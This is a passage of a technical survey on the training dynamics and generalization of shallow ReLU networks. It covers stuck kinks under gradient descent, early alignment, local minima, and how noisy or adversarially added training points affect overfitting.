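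The share of runs with an escaping kink fell roughly like m^(−1/2), even at small widths. Stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random batch instead of the whole data set, gave a similar result with batches of 16 points and early stopping. Training ended after ten checks of the loss on a separate validation sample without an improvement of at least 10⁻⁸. These checks were made at regular intervals, which for stochastic training meant every 1,000 batches.

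Early stopping made escapes rarer, especially with a step size of 0.01/m, because some kinks move substantially only late in training. A developer who stops when the validation loss levels off may therefore get a stuck network more often than one who keeps training. Without early stopping, the noise in stochastic gradients might eventually move a kink to the data. The theorem covers only full-batch training, so these simulations are the main evidence for stochastic training.

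Holzmüller and Steinwart also tested a two-dimensional data set of 33 points on eleven arms that point outward from the origin at equal angles. Each arm has points at distances 0.9, 1 and 1.1 from the origin, with labels 1, −2 and 1. These are the same labels as on the right side of the six-point set, and the best straight line along each arm is again zero, with a mean squared error of 2. They trained 1,000 networks for a million passes through the data at each width, doubling the width from 128 up to 8,192.

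Kinks reached training points more often than in one dimension, though less often as the network got wider. Even when a kink reached a training point, the error often did not fall even one part in a million below that of the best straight line on each arm. The one-dimensional simulations count only escapes, so they may overstate how often training succeeds, because a single kink that barely passes a training point can leave the fit almost as bad as before.

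### Inputs on a line

The arms show how much the result depends on the inputs being one-dimensional. If all hidden biases are zero, each unit's output is proportional to the distance from the origin along any ray from the origin, so the network's function is a straight line along each ray. In one dimension there are only two rays, the positive and negative half-lines, so at least three of any five nonzero inputs lie on the same ray.

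In high dimensions, two inputs rarely lie on the same ray, and the network can then fit each label separately without moving its kinks. Du and colleagues proved in 2019 that gradient descent brings sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU networks to zero training loss if no input is a multiple of another. One-dimensional inputs are all multiples of one another, so the two theorems do not contradict each other. The theorems also use different parameterizations, and the network of Du and colleagues has no biases.

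Holzmüller and Steinwart extend their inconsistency result to inputs of any dimension. But refuting universal consistency takes only one distribution on which gradient descent fails, and they can place that distribution's inputs on a line. The result therefore gives little reason to expect the same failure on photographs, for example, where the inputs point in many different directions. It is more relevant to tasks with one or two input variables, such as fitting a curve to measurements over time. Even there, a developer can add a constant input of 1, which gives the network a second dimension, so that the inputs are no longer parallel.

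### Starting the kinks elsewhere

Giving a unit a constant input of 1 with a random weight is the same as giving it a random starting bias. If each bias bᵢ has variance 2, like aᵢ, the kinks start at random positions along the whole line, and about 30 per cent of them lie at distances between 1 and 3 from zero, where the six-point set's inputs are. A wide network with such biases already has enough kinks among the data to fit every point without moving any kinks.

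Whether biases start out random by default depends on the software. TensorFlow and Keras start them at zero, as the theorem requires. PyTorch's linear layer draws its weights uniformly from the range between −1/√d and 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs to the layer. According to *Machine Learning for Astroparticle Physics*, this is a convention inherited from an older library, Lua Torch. PyTorch draws the biases from the same range. With a single input variable, half of the kinks then start between −1 and 1, and a third start at distances between 1 and 3 from zero. The theorem does not apply to this default, but it would apply to a PyTorch network if the developer chose the initialization of He and colleagues and set the biases to zero.

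Kinks that start near zero, but not exactly at it, can also be a problem. *Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks as Splines* measured where the kinks lie in networks of different depths with popular versions of the He initialization, and found them concentrated around the origin. This leaves few kinks among inputs far from the origin. Rescaling the inputs can reduce the problem.

A more direct remedy is to use the training data to choose the biases, so that the kinks start among the inputs. *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* (Steinwart, 2019) examined the consequences of common initialization schemes for ReLU networks, developed an alternative of this kind and tested it in large-scale experiments. The theorem's premise doesn't hold under such a scheme, but the starting weights then depend on the training inputs, including any that an attacker has added.

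Changing the relative learning rates of the two layers has a weaker effect. The parameterization that Du and colleagues use is essentially equivalent to a smaller learning rate for the output weights. If that rate is smaller by a factor of m, slopes and intercepts adjust at similar speeds, so an initial slope error keeps moving the hidden biases for much longer. By a rough estimate from the update rules, each bias then moves by about m^(−1/2) instead of m^(−3/2), enough for about √m of the m kinks to move away from zero. The others stay near zero, and the kernel still has rank four at the start. Holzmüller and Steinwart therefore suggest both a faster first layer and random starting positions for the kinks.

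None of these remedies guarantees a good predictor. The theorem of Du and colleagues covers only training error, and Holzmüller and Steinwart note that it remains unclear whether a network with random biases also does well on new inputs. For the eight-point set, however, a network with low training error reproduces both peaks, so the points at ±4 no longer spoil its fit to the six clean points. They can still affect the curve between and beyond the clean inputs, as any training point can.

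### Other optimizers, losses and depths

The recursion for the four errors depends on the squared loss, because the gradient is proportional to the error only with that loss. It also assumes plain gradient descent and one hidden layer. Holzmüller and Steinwart left open the extension to other losses, other optimization methods and deeper networks. Experiments added in the journal version of their paper indicate that the choice of optimizer and initialization can affect whether training gets stuck.

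Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients, so weights with small gradients move about as fast as weights with large ones. This should weaken the difference in speed between slopes and intercepts, since a hidden bias no longer needs a large error to move.

Gradient descent can also leave a ReLU network too nearly linear in classification. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues compared gradient descent with Adam on two-layer ReLU networks that separate two classes of normally distributed data. Gradient descent learned a straight decision boundary with a smaller margin than the best possible boundary, and Adam was more resistant to this preference for simple solutions. Their study does not involve zero intercepts or added points. Also, a straight boundary that separates the classes imperfectly may still be useful, whereas the straight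 lines in the six-point example have no predictive value.

*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) proves that, with high probability, the training loss of a deep ReLU network does not converge to its lowest possible value. The result holds for a large class of optimizers, including stochastic gradient descent with and without momentum, RMSprop and Adam. The probability of reaching that value shrinks at least exponentially as the first hidden layer gets wider or the network gets deeper.

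This extends the failure to reach a global minimum well beyond two-layer networks, but the failure is weaker, because a network can miss the lowest possible loss by a tiny amount and still predict well. Holzmüller and Steinwart's theorem, by contrast, shows that the loss stays above a bound that can be far from zero. Someone would need to prove a similar bound for deep networks or for Adam before claiming that three added points have the same effect there.

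Depth could make the network either more or less likely to stay stuck. *Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks as Splines* found that deeper networks start with smaller changes of slope at their kinks, so their initial functions are flatter. But a unit in the second hidden layer receives the outputs of many first-layer units and can bend wherever its input crosses zero, even if all the first-layer kinks stay at x = 0. If all biases start at zero, these crossings also start at x = 0, because the unit's input is a straight line through the origin on each side, so the biases would still have to move before the unit could bend anywhere else.

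### Would training have succeeded without the added points?

The theorem does not settle this question, and the simulations with shifted labels suggest that at small widths training would often have failed anyway.

On the six clean points of the eight-point example, the network has to raise its intercepts from zero to 1/3, the height of the flat least-squares lines. By a rough estimate from the update rules, which the paper does not include, c moves by about 2/9 and each hidden bias moves by about one ninth of its unit's output weight. Together, the hidden biases contribute the remaining 1/9 on each side.

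A kink therefore leaves the interval from −1 to 1 only if the unit's output weight is more than nine times as large as its aᵢ. For normally distributed starting weights, the expected number of such units is about 0.07·√m.

| Width m | Expected number of escaping kinks | Chance that no kink escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7 | about 50% |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | about 11% |
| 10,000 | 7 | about 0.1% |

At width 100, about half of the networks would then get stuck on the clean data too. They would output 1/3 everywhere, which fits the clean points only slightly better than the lines they learn with the two added points, so the attack makes little difference to them. At width 10,000, almost every network has at least a few kinks among the clean data. The units with these kinks may not grow enough to form the two peaks, since an escaped kink often achieved little in the experiment with eleven arms.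 If they do, the network fits the clean points well without the added points and badly with them, and the attack matters mainly in very wide networks.

The lemma produces the six-point set by adding two points to four, and those four alone are a clearer case. They lie on two straight lines, with intercepts 4 and −4, so the network only has to correct its slopes and intercepts. The recursion predicts that it will do this slowly but almost completely. This estimate is again approximate, because an intercept of 4 moves the biases far enough for about 1.2·√m kinks to cross the nearest inputs. However, the units with these kinks have small weights, and their combined effect on the function shrinks as the network gets wider. A wide network should therefore come close to zero loss on the four points alone, but the two added points prevent this.

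So the added points are most likely to cause the failure when the clean data are easy for the network to learn, as they are here. If the clean data follow a genuine curve, a network of moderate width whose biases start at zero may get stuck even without the added points. In that case, adding them mostly changes which pair of straight lines the network learns.

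## Small data sets that decide the outcome under other training conditions

In Holzmüller and Steinwart's theorem, the kinks of a wide network start at zero and lazy training keeps them near it. If the weights start much smaller, they have to grow many times over before the output becomes noticeable, and the hidden units can turn a long way in the meantime. A few training points can still decide the outcome, because they determine the directions in which the units turn. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021) proved a result of this kind for points added to existing data in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*. Other researchers designed whole data sets on which training fails, but those examples are less informative about what an attacker could do, because someone who adds points does not choose the clean data.

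### Classifiers that start from small weights

Lyu and colleagues study networks of the form

f(x) = a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + aₘφ(wₘ·x),

where x is a vector of inputs, each wₖ is a vector of weights, and φ is a leaky ReLU: φ(z) equals z for positive z and αz for negative z, with α between 0 and 1. There are no biases. The labels are +1 and −1, and the sign of f(x) gives the predicted class. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), shrinks as f(x) moves further to the correct side of zero. The theorems concern gradient flow, which is the limit of gradient descent for infinitely small steps.

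The logistic loss never reaches zero, so the network's weights keep growing even after it classifies every training point correctly, and only their proportions still matter. The margin is the smallest value of y·f(x) over the training points, divided by the sum of the squares of all the weights. Lyu and Li showed in 2020 that the proportions end up satisfying the first-order conditions for the largest margin. However, a network can satisfy these conditions and still have a margin much smaller than the largest possible.

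Training does find the largest margin on symmetric data. A data set is symmetric if it contains (−x, −y) whenever it contains (x, y). Giving every unit a partner with the signs of aₖ and wₖ reversed does not lower the margin on such data, and it makes the function linear, since φ(z) − φ(−z) = (1 + α)z. If a straight boundary through the origin can separate the two classes, every network with the largest margin is linear. A network of width m trained from small enough random weights reaches the linear classifier with the largest margin with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(m−1)).

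The exception comes from the random initialization. Let μ be the average of y·x over the training set. While the weights are small, each wₖ turns towards either μ or −μ, depending on the sign of the sum of aₖ and the initial component of wₖ along μ. The linear classifier requires units that turn in each direction. All m units turn the same way with probability 2^(−(m−1)), which is about 0.2 per cent for ten units.

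### Three added points that keep the boundary straight

Without symmetry, training can miss the largest margin. Take any clean data set that a straight boundary through the origin separates, and choose the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest clean points. Let w* be the unit vector at right angles to this boundary that points into the positive side, and let e be a unit vector along the boundary. Lyu and colleagues add exactly three points, all with the label +1:

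Hw*, εw* + Ke and εw* − Ke,

where H and K are large and ε is small. If we draw the boundary as a horizontal line with the positive class above it, one added point lies high above the origin. The other two lie just above the line, equally far out to the left and to the right. All three are on the side that matches their label.

A network of any width m then learns a multiple of φ(w*·x) with probability at least 1 − 2^(−m), provided its initial weights are small enough. Its decision boundary is a straight line, even though some network with a bent boundary has a larger margin.

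For example, let the clean data be (0, 1) with label +1 and (0, −1) with label −1, and let α be 1/2. We can add (0, 40), (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1), which satisfy the data conditions in the proof. Let u be the horizontal coordinate and v the height. The network learns a multiple of φ(v), whose boundary is the line v = 0, 0.1 away from two of the added points. The function φ(v + 1.7u) + φ(v − 1.7u) also classifies all five points correctly. Its boundary is an upside-down V with its tip at the origin, and every training point is at least 0.58 away from it. This function has a margin of about 0.127, compared with 0.05 for the learned function.

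The high point contributes so much to the average of y·x that every unit ends up pointing almost straight up or straight down. Units with positive output weights point up, and in the example they grow at nearly twice the exponential rate of the others. By the time they have grown 10,000-fold, the units with negative output weights have grown only about 120-fold and hardly affect the output. The boundary can bend only if some of the upward units tilt left and others tilt right. But they are all on the same side of zero at every training point, so training turns them all in the same direction and they stay together.

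The two low points rule out a solution made only of units with negative output weights, because they are the training points closest to the boundary and they share a label. The random initialization matters only if it contains no unit with a positive output weight, which happens with probability 2^(−m).

These three points do much less damage than the ones in Holzmüller and Steinwart's construction. The straight boundary still classifies every clean point correctly. In the example, training on the two clean points alone would produce the same boundary, because those points are symmetric, so the added points change no predicted class. With other clean data, training without the added points might have produced a bent boundary. The added points would then change the predictions for inputs between the bent boundary and the straight one.

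The theorem requires a small enough starting scale, but the paper gives no value for that scale, which may depend on the random draw. The proof's lower limit for H contains sums over all the clean points, so it can grow with the data set, much as the added labels do in the regression case. Lyu and colleagues derive the result from a more general theorem, which mainly requires that the data have one strongly dominant direction and that nearly all the points closest to the boundary share a label. Some clean data sets may meet both requirements without any added points.

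### How small units turn towards the data

The early turning also happens in regression with ordinary ReLU units. Maennel and colleagues described it in 2018 with heuristic arguments for infinitely small starting weights. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) proved a version for a finite starting scale λ. Each unit starts with weights of size about λ/√m, and the absolute value of its output weight a is at least the length of its input weight vector w.

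While the weights are small, the network outputs almost zero, so the error at each point is nearly equal to the label. With the squared loss, gradient flow then changes a unit's weights at the rates

dw/dt = a·D(w) and da/dt = w·D(w),

where D(w) is the sum of y·x over the points at which the unit is active, divided by n. The unit needs a time proportional to ln(1/λ) to grow to a noticeable size, but the speed at which it turns does not depend on λ. If λ is small enough, the directions settle before the output changes much.

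A unit with a positive output weight turns towards D(w). As it turns, the set of points where it is active may change, which changes D(w). The unit stops turning when it reaches a D(w) whose direction keeps the same points active. Such a D(w) is called an extremal vector. Each pattern of active points has at most one, and most patterns have none. Boursier and Flammarion prove that almost every unit soon lies along one of these few directions or becomes inactive at all training points, in which case it never moves again. The proof excludes units that initially point almost exactly the wrong way, because they can take arbitrarily long to turn.

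### A three-point data set on which training stops at a line

The points (−0.9, 1), (0, 0.1) and (0.9, 1) form a V. The network also receives a constant input of 1, which in the lazy setting would let a wide network avoid the failure Holzmüller and Steinwart describe. Two hidden units are enough to fit the points, as in relu(0.05 + 1.056x) + relu(0.05 − 1.056x). But Boursier and Flammarion prove that, below a starting scale that depends only on the data, the network's outputs at all three points end up on the least-squares line, whatever the network's width. Here that line is flat at 0.7, and the loss stays at 0.09.

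A unit with a positive output weight that starts out active only at the left-hand point turns towards that point's input vector, (−0.9, 1). Before it gets there, it becomes active at the middle point and then at the right-hand point, because the three input vectors lie within 90 degrees of one another. The only extremal vector is (0, 0.7). All units with positive output weights, except those inactive at all three points, turn towards it, and their kinks move far outside the data. These units then grow together like a single unit until the output reaches 0.7.

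At that stage the errors y − f(x) are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3. They cancel, as they do on any least-squares line, so a unit that is active at all three points stops changing. A unit with a positive output weight that was active only at one of the outer points could still lower the loss, but no such unit remains. Units with negative output weights cannot help, because subtracting a ReLU unit's output never lowers the loss with these errors. That output is a convex function of x, so its value at the middle point is at most the average of its values at the outer points.

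The theorem covers a range of V-shaped data sets, in which each input and label can vary by almost 1/6, so the outcome does not require labels as exact as those in Holzmüller and Steinwart's lemma. In an experiment on three points outside this range, the network also learned the least-squares line after two million steps.

Boursier and Flammarion treat the three points as a complete data set, but we can also view the middle one as an addition. By the same mechanism, a network trained on only the two outer points would learn a constant output of 1, which fits them perfectly. Adding (0, 0.1) lowers the output at both to 0.7, even though a network could fit all three points. The added point does no more harm here than it would in ordinary linear regression, but it is surprising that a network with thousands of units responds to it in the same way.

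### Starts and activations that avoid the trap

The trap holds at every width, but it depends on how training starts. The network needs at least one unit that has a positive output weight and is active at some training point, which a wide, randomly initialized network almost always has. The relative size of the two layers' initial weights matters more. If the input weights can start larger than the output weights, some output weights change sign during the early phase. The network then keeps units pointing in all directions and, according to Boursier and Flammarion, fits the three points perfectly. In their experiments, however, training from such a start still failed on a more complicated data set.

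Leaky ReLU units also avoid this trap if the network is wide enough for its starting scale. A leaky unit is never completely inactive, and some units turn so slowly that they can still grow in a useful direction later. Boursier and Flammarion expect that a more complex data set could trap a leaky network too, and they believe the same failure can occur in classification, but they leave both questions open.

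Whether training ends at a saddle point or a local minimum also depends on the initial weights. If each unit's input weights and output weight start with exactly equal magnitude, some units can shrink to zero. Training can then end at a saddle point, which it would escape if the weights were changed slightly in the right direction. If every output weight starts strictly larger in magnitude than its unit's input weights, training ends at a local minimum.

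Chizat and Bach proved in 2018 that infinitely wide networks can reach the lowest possible loss if their units keep covering all directions during training. The three-point result is consistent with this because their proof relies on a smooth activation function, and the ReLU has a corner at zero. Wojtowytsch extended the conclusion to ReLU networks in 2020, but only for infinitely many training points.

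### How the number of samples changes the result

Settling on a line can be an advantage if the underlying relationship is linear. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied inputs with d coordinates whose labels are a linear function of the input plus random noise. If the number of samples n exceeds a threshold of order d³·log d, a network of any width m that starts from small weights learns a function with two linear pieces. One piece is the least-squares fit to the samples for which the true linear function is positive, and the other is the least-squares fit to the rest. This fails with probability at most of order d²/n + 2^(−m).

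Holzmüller and Steinwart's networks also learn one least-squares fit on each side of the origin. In their examples these fits miss the pattern in the data, but here both fits are close to the true function and the remaining training error is mostly noise.

The number of samples determines how many directions the units can settle in. If the inputs are all orthogonal, which is possible only for n up to d, there are on the order of 2ⁿ extremal vectors and the units stay spread out. As n grows, D(w) approaches its average over the data distribution, with an error of order √(d·log n/n). Under the theorem's assumptions, only two extremal vectors then remain, one close to the direction of the true function and one close to its opposite. The units gather into two groups, so the network can compute only what a two-unit network could.

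The assumptions are restrictive, since the inputs must be symmetrically distributed with nearly uncorrelated coordinates, and none may lie close to the plane where the true function is zero. Boursier and Flammarion therefore also ran experiments without the last restriction, using networks of 10,000 units and inputs with five coordinates. With fewer than about 3,000 samples, the networks fitted every label, including the noise, and predicted new data considerably worse than least squares did. With more samples, they stopped fitting every label, and their test loss fell close to the noise level. The share of units pointing within about 26 degrees of the least-squares direction or its opposite rose from 31 per cent with 500 samples to 91 per cent with 5,000.

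Further experiments with Adam, with a smoother activation function and with a more complex target gave similar results. Qiao and colleagues had explained the lack of a perfect fit differently for inputs with one coordinate. They argued that with many samples, perfect fits are unstable under gradient descent with large steps. Boursier and Flammarion still found no perfect fit at very small learning rates, so step size cannot be the only cause.

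This work studies random samples and does not test added points, but the threshold affects what an added point could do. Below the threshold, a network that fits every label must also fit the added point. Above it, an ordinary added point only shifts a least-squares fit to thousands of other points. An extreme point might also change the directions in which the units gather. The theorem does not rule this out because it assumes that all samples come from the same distribution.

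### Data sets designed to trap small networks

Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local Minima in Training of Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest data sets that give a network a bad local minimum, meaning a weight setting that no small change improves, although a better setting exists elsewhere. They chose every data point themselves, and for most of their examples they proved only that the minimum exists, not how often training ends there.

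Their simplest example has one hidden unit and five points: (−1, 3), (1, −3), (3, 0), (4, 1) and (5, 2). The function relu(x − 3) passes through the last three points and outputs zero at the first two, so its squared errors add up to 18. A small change of the weights leaves the unit inactive at the first two inputs and can only shift both outputs by the same amount c. The squared errors at those two points then add up to (3 − c)² + (3 + c)² = 18 + 2c², so no small change can bring the total below 18, although relu(−7x − 4) has a total of 14.

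Six points are enough to give a network with two hidden units a bad local minimum. The points are (−1, 5), (0, 0), (1, −1), (10, −3), (11, −4) and (12, −5), and the network can fit them all exactly with −1 + relu(1 − 5x) − relu(x − 8). At the bad minimum, it computes −3 + relu(13/3 − 3x) − relu(x − 10). This function fits the three right-hand points exactly but follows the least-squares line through the three on the left, which no straight line fits exactly. The total squared error is 8/3. As in Holzmüller and Steinwart's examples, the errors around the line cancel, so training doesn't move a kink to where it would improve the fit.

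If the first label is 3 instead of 5 and the last is −6 instead of −5, a network with three units has two local minima. In one, it uses two units for the left-hand points and one for the right-hand points, with a total squared error of 1/6. In the other, the split is reversed and the error is 2/3. Świrszcz and colleagues point out that an unlucky initialization can divide the inputs among the units in the worse way, and gradient descent may then be unable to correct it.

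They also built data sets that can trap a network with two sigmoid units, whose outputs rise smoothly from 0 to 1, in a poor local minimum. Guesswork failed repeatedly, so they fixed the weights and used gradient descent to move the data points until the gradient of the loss at those weights vanished. One resulting set of ten points has a local minimum where the network classifies only four points correctly, although other weights classify eight correctly. They conjecture that no set of nine points can trap this network.

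The existence of a bad local minimum is weak evidence by itself, because ReLU networks have one on practically every regression data set. If every unit in a layer is inactive at all training points, the gradient can't reactivate any of them, and the network outputs the average label everywhere. Świrszcz and colleagues prove that this is a local minimum for any finite data set. It is not a global minimum if the first layer has at least three units and the average label at some input differs from the average over the whole set. But a wide network with ordinary random weights is very unlikely to start with a whole layer inactive.

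Świrszcz and colleagues measured how often training from random weights succeeds on one of their data sets, "flattened XOR". It has only four points in the plane: (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.6) in one class, and (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.2) in the other. The classes alternate along a shallow curve. The table shows the share of random starts from which networks learned to classify all four points correctly.

| Hidden units | ReLU, gradient descent | ReLU, Adam | Sigmoid, gradient descent | Sigmoid, Adam |
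|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 7% | 62% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 34% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 66% | 50% | 100% | 2% |
| 5 | 68% | 51% | 100% | 27% |
| 6 | 69% | 61% | 100% | 17% |
| 7 | 86% | 69% | 100% | 58% |

ReLU networks of every width in the table can succeed or fail on the same four points, depending on their starting weights. Adding units makes success more likely, whereas in Holzmüller and Steinwart's setting it makes failure more certain. At every width, the ReLU networks succeed less often on the flattened set than on the usual XOR square. Under gradient descent the gap varies, with the success rate falling from 89 to 69 per cent for six units but only from 89 to 86 per cent for seven. The gap is larger under Adam, where the rate for seven units falls from 97 to 69 per cent. A low rate does not prove that the network is in a local minimum, since very slow training would look the same.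 But these runs do not support the idea that switching to Adam reliably frees a small network that gets stuck under gradient descent.

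## How far the effect of one wrong point reaches

A wrong label has a local effect if it changes the learned function only at nearby inputs, and a global effect if it also changes the function far away. The three-point theorem describes an extreme global effect, in which the added points determine the function's shape over the whole data set. In other settings, how far the effect reaches depends on how the learner sets the function's values between training points.

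Suppose the training inputs are 0, 0.1, …, 1 and every label should be 0, but the label at 0.9 is 1. If we join neighbouring points by straight lines, the result is zero except for a triangle of width 0.2 and height 1. Its mean squared error over the interval is 0.2/3, or about 0.067. With 101 equally spaced points, the triangle is ten times narrower and the error is about 0.0067.

The least-squares line through the same 11 points rises from −0.09 at x = 0 to 0.27 at x = 1, so the wrong label changes the output at every input except 0.25, where the line crosses zero. But the line averages over all the labels, so its mean squared error is only 0.019 with 11 points and 0.0003 with 101. This error shrinks roughly like 1/n², while the triangle's shrinks like 1/n. A wrong label can therefore cause less overall error when it changes the output almost everywhere than when it changes only the outputs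 near it.

A large wrong label, such as 100, makes the triangle taller but no wider, while it causes large errors in the line almost everywhere. To keep the line's errors the same size as the data set grows, the wrong label has to grow in proportion to n, as the added labels do in Holzmüller and Steinwart's construction.

A polynomial of degree ten also passes through all 11 points. If the wrong label is at 0.5 instead, this polynomial equals 4.9 at x = 0.05. With 21 points and a polynomial of degree 20, the value at x = 0.025 is about −1,200. The wrong label affects the whole polynomial here, and more data makes the effect worse.

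### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Large data sets usually contain many wrong labels, so researchers ask what happens when the number of points grows and the share of wrong labels stays the same. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) sort learning methods by the limit of their expected error on new data. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest that any function could achieve on such noisy data. It is tempered if the error levels off above that value, and catastrophic if the error grows without limit. In classification, overfitting is catastrophic if the method's predictions become no better than random guesses.

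Joining points by straight lines is tempered. If each label in the example is 1 instead of 0 with probability p, independently of the others, the mean squared error is 2p/3 + p²/3 for any number of points. More data makes the triangles narrower but also more numerous. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training point, is tempered for the same reason. With many points, its prediction is wrong with probability close to p. So a local effect is not enough to make overfitting benign. The bumps around the wrong labels must also become so narrow that their total width goes to zero.

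Benign and tempered overfitting can both occur in the same family of methods. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) studies predictors that average the training labels, with weights that fall with distance at a rate set by an exponent β. The paper shows that overfitting is benign when β equals the input dimension d, and tempered when β is larger. For larger β, only wrong labels near an input affect the prediction there.

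Mallinar and colleagues found tempered overfitting in practical networks. They flipped a share of the training labels in a task of telling animals from vehicles, then trained a large image classifier until it fitted every label. Its error on correctly labelled test images rose with the share of flipped labels and did not go to zero as the training set grew. In similar experiments, networks came close to benign behavior when training was stopped early, because they had learned the main pattern but not yet the wrong labels. In a simple regression task, the test error first fell almost to the optimum, then rose again as the network began to fit the noise.

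### Spikes in one-dimensional ReLU networks

Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, give the most detailed answer for one input variable. They study the two-layer ReLU network that passes through every training point with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases. The network can have any number of units, and it includes a straight-line term that does not count towards the sum.

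The characterization of the minimum-norm network implies that, on the 11 points with one wrong label, the network computes exactly the triangle between 0 and 1. The network differs from the function that joins the points with straight lines where that function bends in the same direction at two neighbouring points. For example, suppose four neighbouring points are (0.4, 0), (0.41, 0.1), (0.49, 0.1) and (0.5, 0), and the labels on either side of them are zero. Joining the points with straight lines gives a flat top of height 0.1, while the minimum-norm network extends the two steep sides until they meet at x = 0.45, at a height of 0.5. The changes in slope add up to the same total for both functions, but the penalty on the biases makes the norm smaller for one sharp kink in the middle than for two kinks further apart.

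The height of such a spike is roughly the label error times the width of the middle gap, divided by the wider of the two outer gaps. With randomly drawn inputs, both outer gaps are sometimes tiny. The probability that a spike is higher than H falls only like 1/H², which makes the average of H² infinite. As a result, Joshi and colleagues prove that the type of overfitting depends on how one measures the error:

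- For inputs drawn at random, the mean absolute error is tempered, and so is the average of |error|^q for any q from 1 up to, but not including, 2.
- For q = 2, the mean squared error, and for any larger q, overfitting is catastrophic when the noise is normally distributed and the true function is zero.
- For equally spaced inputs, overfitting is tempered for every q of at least 1, because a spike can at most double the height.

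The tempered results for random inputs hold with probability approaching one, but the error averaged over all possible training sets is infinite even for q = 1. This is because the network continues the line through the last two points beyond the outermost points, and that line can be arbitrarily steep if the two points are close together.

These theorems describe the network with the smallest weights, which gradient descent may not find. Joshi and colleagues note that the implicit bias of gradient descent is not yet well understood for regression with ReLU networks, although Shevchenko and colleagues observed similar spikes in trained networks. With large steps, gradient descent may not fit the wrong labels, and *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) shows that gradient descent can still generalize.

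### How the input dimension changes the effect

In classification only the sign of the output matters, so the height of a spike does not add to the error. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir, 2023) studies the simplest case, in which the correct label is always +1 and each training label flips to −1 with probability p. The paper measures the clean error, the share of inputs at which the trained network does not output a positive number.

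For inputs drawn uniformly from [0, 1], overfitting is tempered. If training ends at a local optimum of the margin problem described earlier, the clean error is proportional to p, apart from a term that shrinks as the sample grows. There, the network's output rises in a straight line from −1 at an isolated wrong label to +1 at the next point, so the output has the wrong sign over half of that gap. Theory guarantees only that training reaches a point satisfying the first-order conditions, and at such a point the clean error lies between constant multiples of p⁵ and √p. Neither result depends on the network's width once the network can fit the data.

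In high dimensions, overfitting can be benign. The inputs now lie on a sphere whose dimension d is at least of the order of n², up to logarithmic factors, so any two of them are almost perpendicular. A network can use its biases to output a positive number by default and use a few weights to make an exception for each wrong label. Classifying each correct point separately would need much larger weights, because correct points far outnumber wrong ones. A network whose margin is close to the largest possible therefore uses the default. A new random input is nearly perpendicular to all the wrong points and doesn't trigger their exceptions, so the clean error falls exponentially as d grows. This result holds only if p is below a fixed constant.

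This argument depends on the biases. In a network with two hidden units and no biases, if all labels are +1, units that point in opposite directions and have positive output weights give a positive output at almost every input. A single label of −1 forces at least one output weight to be negative, so the output can be positive only where the other unit is active, which is at most half of the sphere. Kornowski and colleagues conclude that any such network that fits a data set with at least one wrong label has a clean error of at least 1/2, however many correct points there are. This holds for any training method that fits the data.

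Wider networks without biases can avoid this failure but are not guaranteed to. For perpendicular training inputs and k wrong labels, Kornowski and colleagues construct networks that satisfy the first-order conditions for the largest margin and still have a clean error of at least 1/2 − 2^(−k), or about 0.47 with five wrong labels. They do not show that training from random weights reaches these networks.

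Their experiments suggest that the change from tempered to benign is gradual. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden units and biases on either 500 or 2,000 points until the networks fitted every label. When the dimension was low compared with the number of points, the clean error rose almost in proportion to p. As the dimension grew, the clean error approached zero for small p but stayed well above zero for p near one half. Changing the width from 50 to 3,000 units made little difference, and three-layer networks behaved similarly.

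Benign overfitting may not require high dimension. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all results on benign overfitting in neural networks require a dimension well above the number of points. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (2025) is an exception. With a special choice of starting weights, training error and excess error both go to zero as the sample grows and the dimension stays fixed.

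A network can fit noisy labels and still have low average error on random test inputs, which is called benign overfitting. But a low average doesn't rule out large errors when those inputs are changed slightly by an adversary. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that fitting noisy labels can greatly increase the error under such changes, even when the true function is robust to them.

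### When an adversary chooses the wrong labels

Most of these theorems assume that wrong labels occur at random, but an adversary could put them where they do the most damage. When the learned function joins equally spaced points with straight lines, the placement of wrong labels makes little difference to the error. With a tenth of the labels wrong at random, the mean squared error in the example is 0.07. An adversary does best by changing a run of neighbouring labels, which merges the triangles into one block and raises the error to about 0.1. The effect is still local, but the adversary can choose which inputs get wrong predictions.

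The minimum-norm network also tolerates adversarial labels if the inputs are equally spaced. Joshi and colleagues' limits on the height of a spike hold for any labels, and in each gap they depend only on the four nearest points. Suppose all correct labels are 0 and an adversary can set a share p of them to any values between −1 and 1. Each wrong label can then affect at most four gaps, and the output never exceeds 2 in size, so the mean squared error is at most about 16p. The paper does not state this bound, but it follows from the limits on spike height.

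The bound fails if the adversary can also choose inputs. For example, the adversary could add (0.401, 0.1) and (0.499, 0.1) to the same 11 equally spaced points, now with all labels correct. Each added label is wrong by only 0.1, but the sides of the spike have slopes of 100 and −100, so they meet at a height of 5 and the mean squared error over [0, 1] is about 0.83. Halving the distance between the added points and their clean neighbours doubles the height, so the error has no upper limit, even though the function changes only between 0.4 and 0.5.

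One added point near the edge of the data is enough to change the network's outputs far beyond that edge. If we add (0.999, 0.1), the minimum-norm network continues the line through this point and (1, 0) to the right, so it outputs −10 at x = 1.1 and −100 at x = 2. Its mean squared error between 0 and 1 is only about 0.0003, so a test on inputs from this original range would hardly reveal the change.

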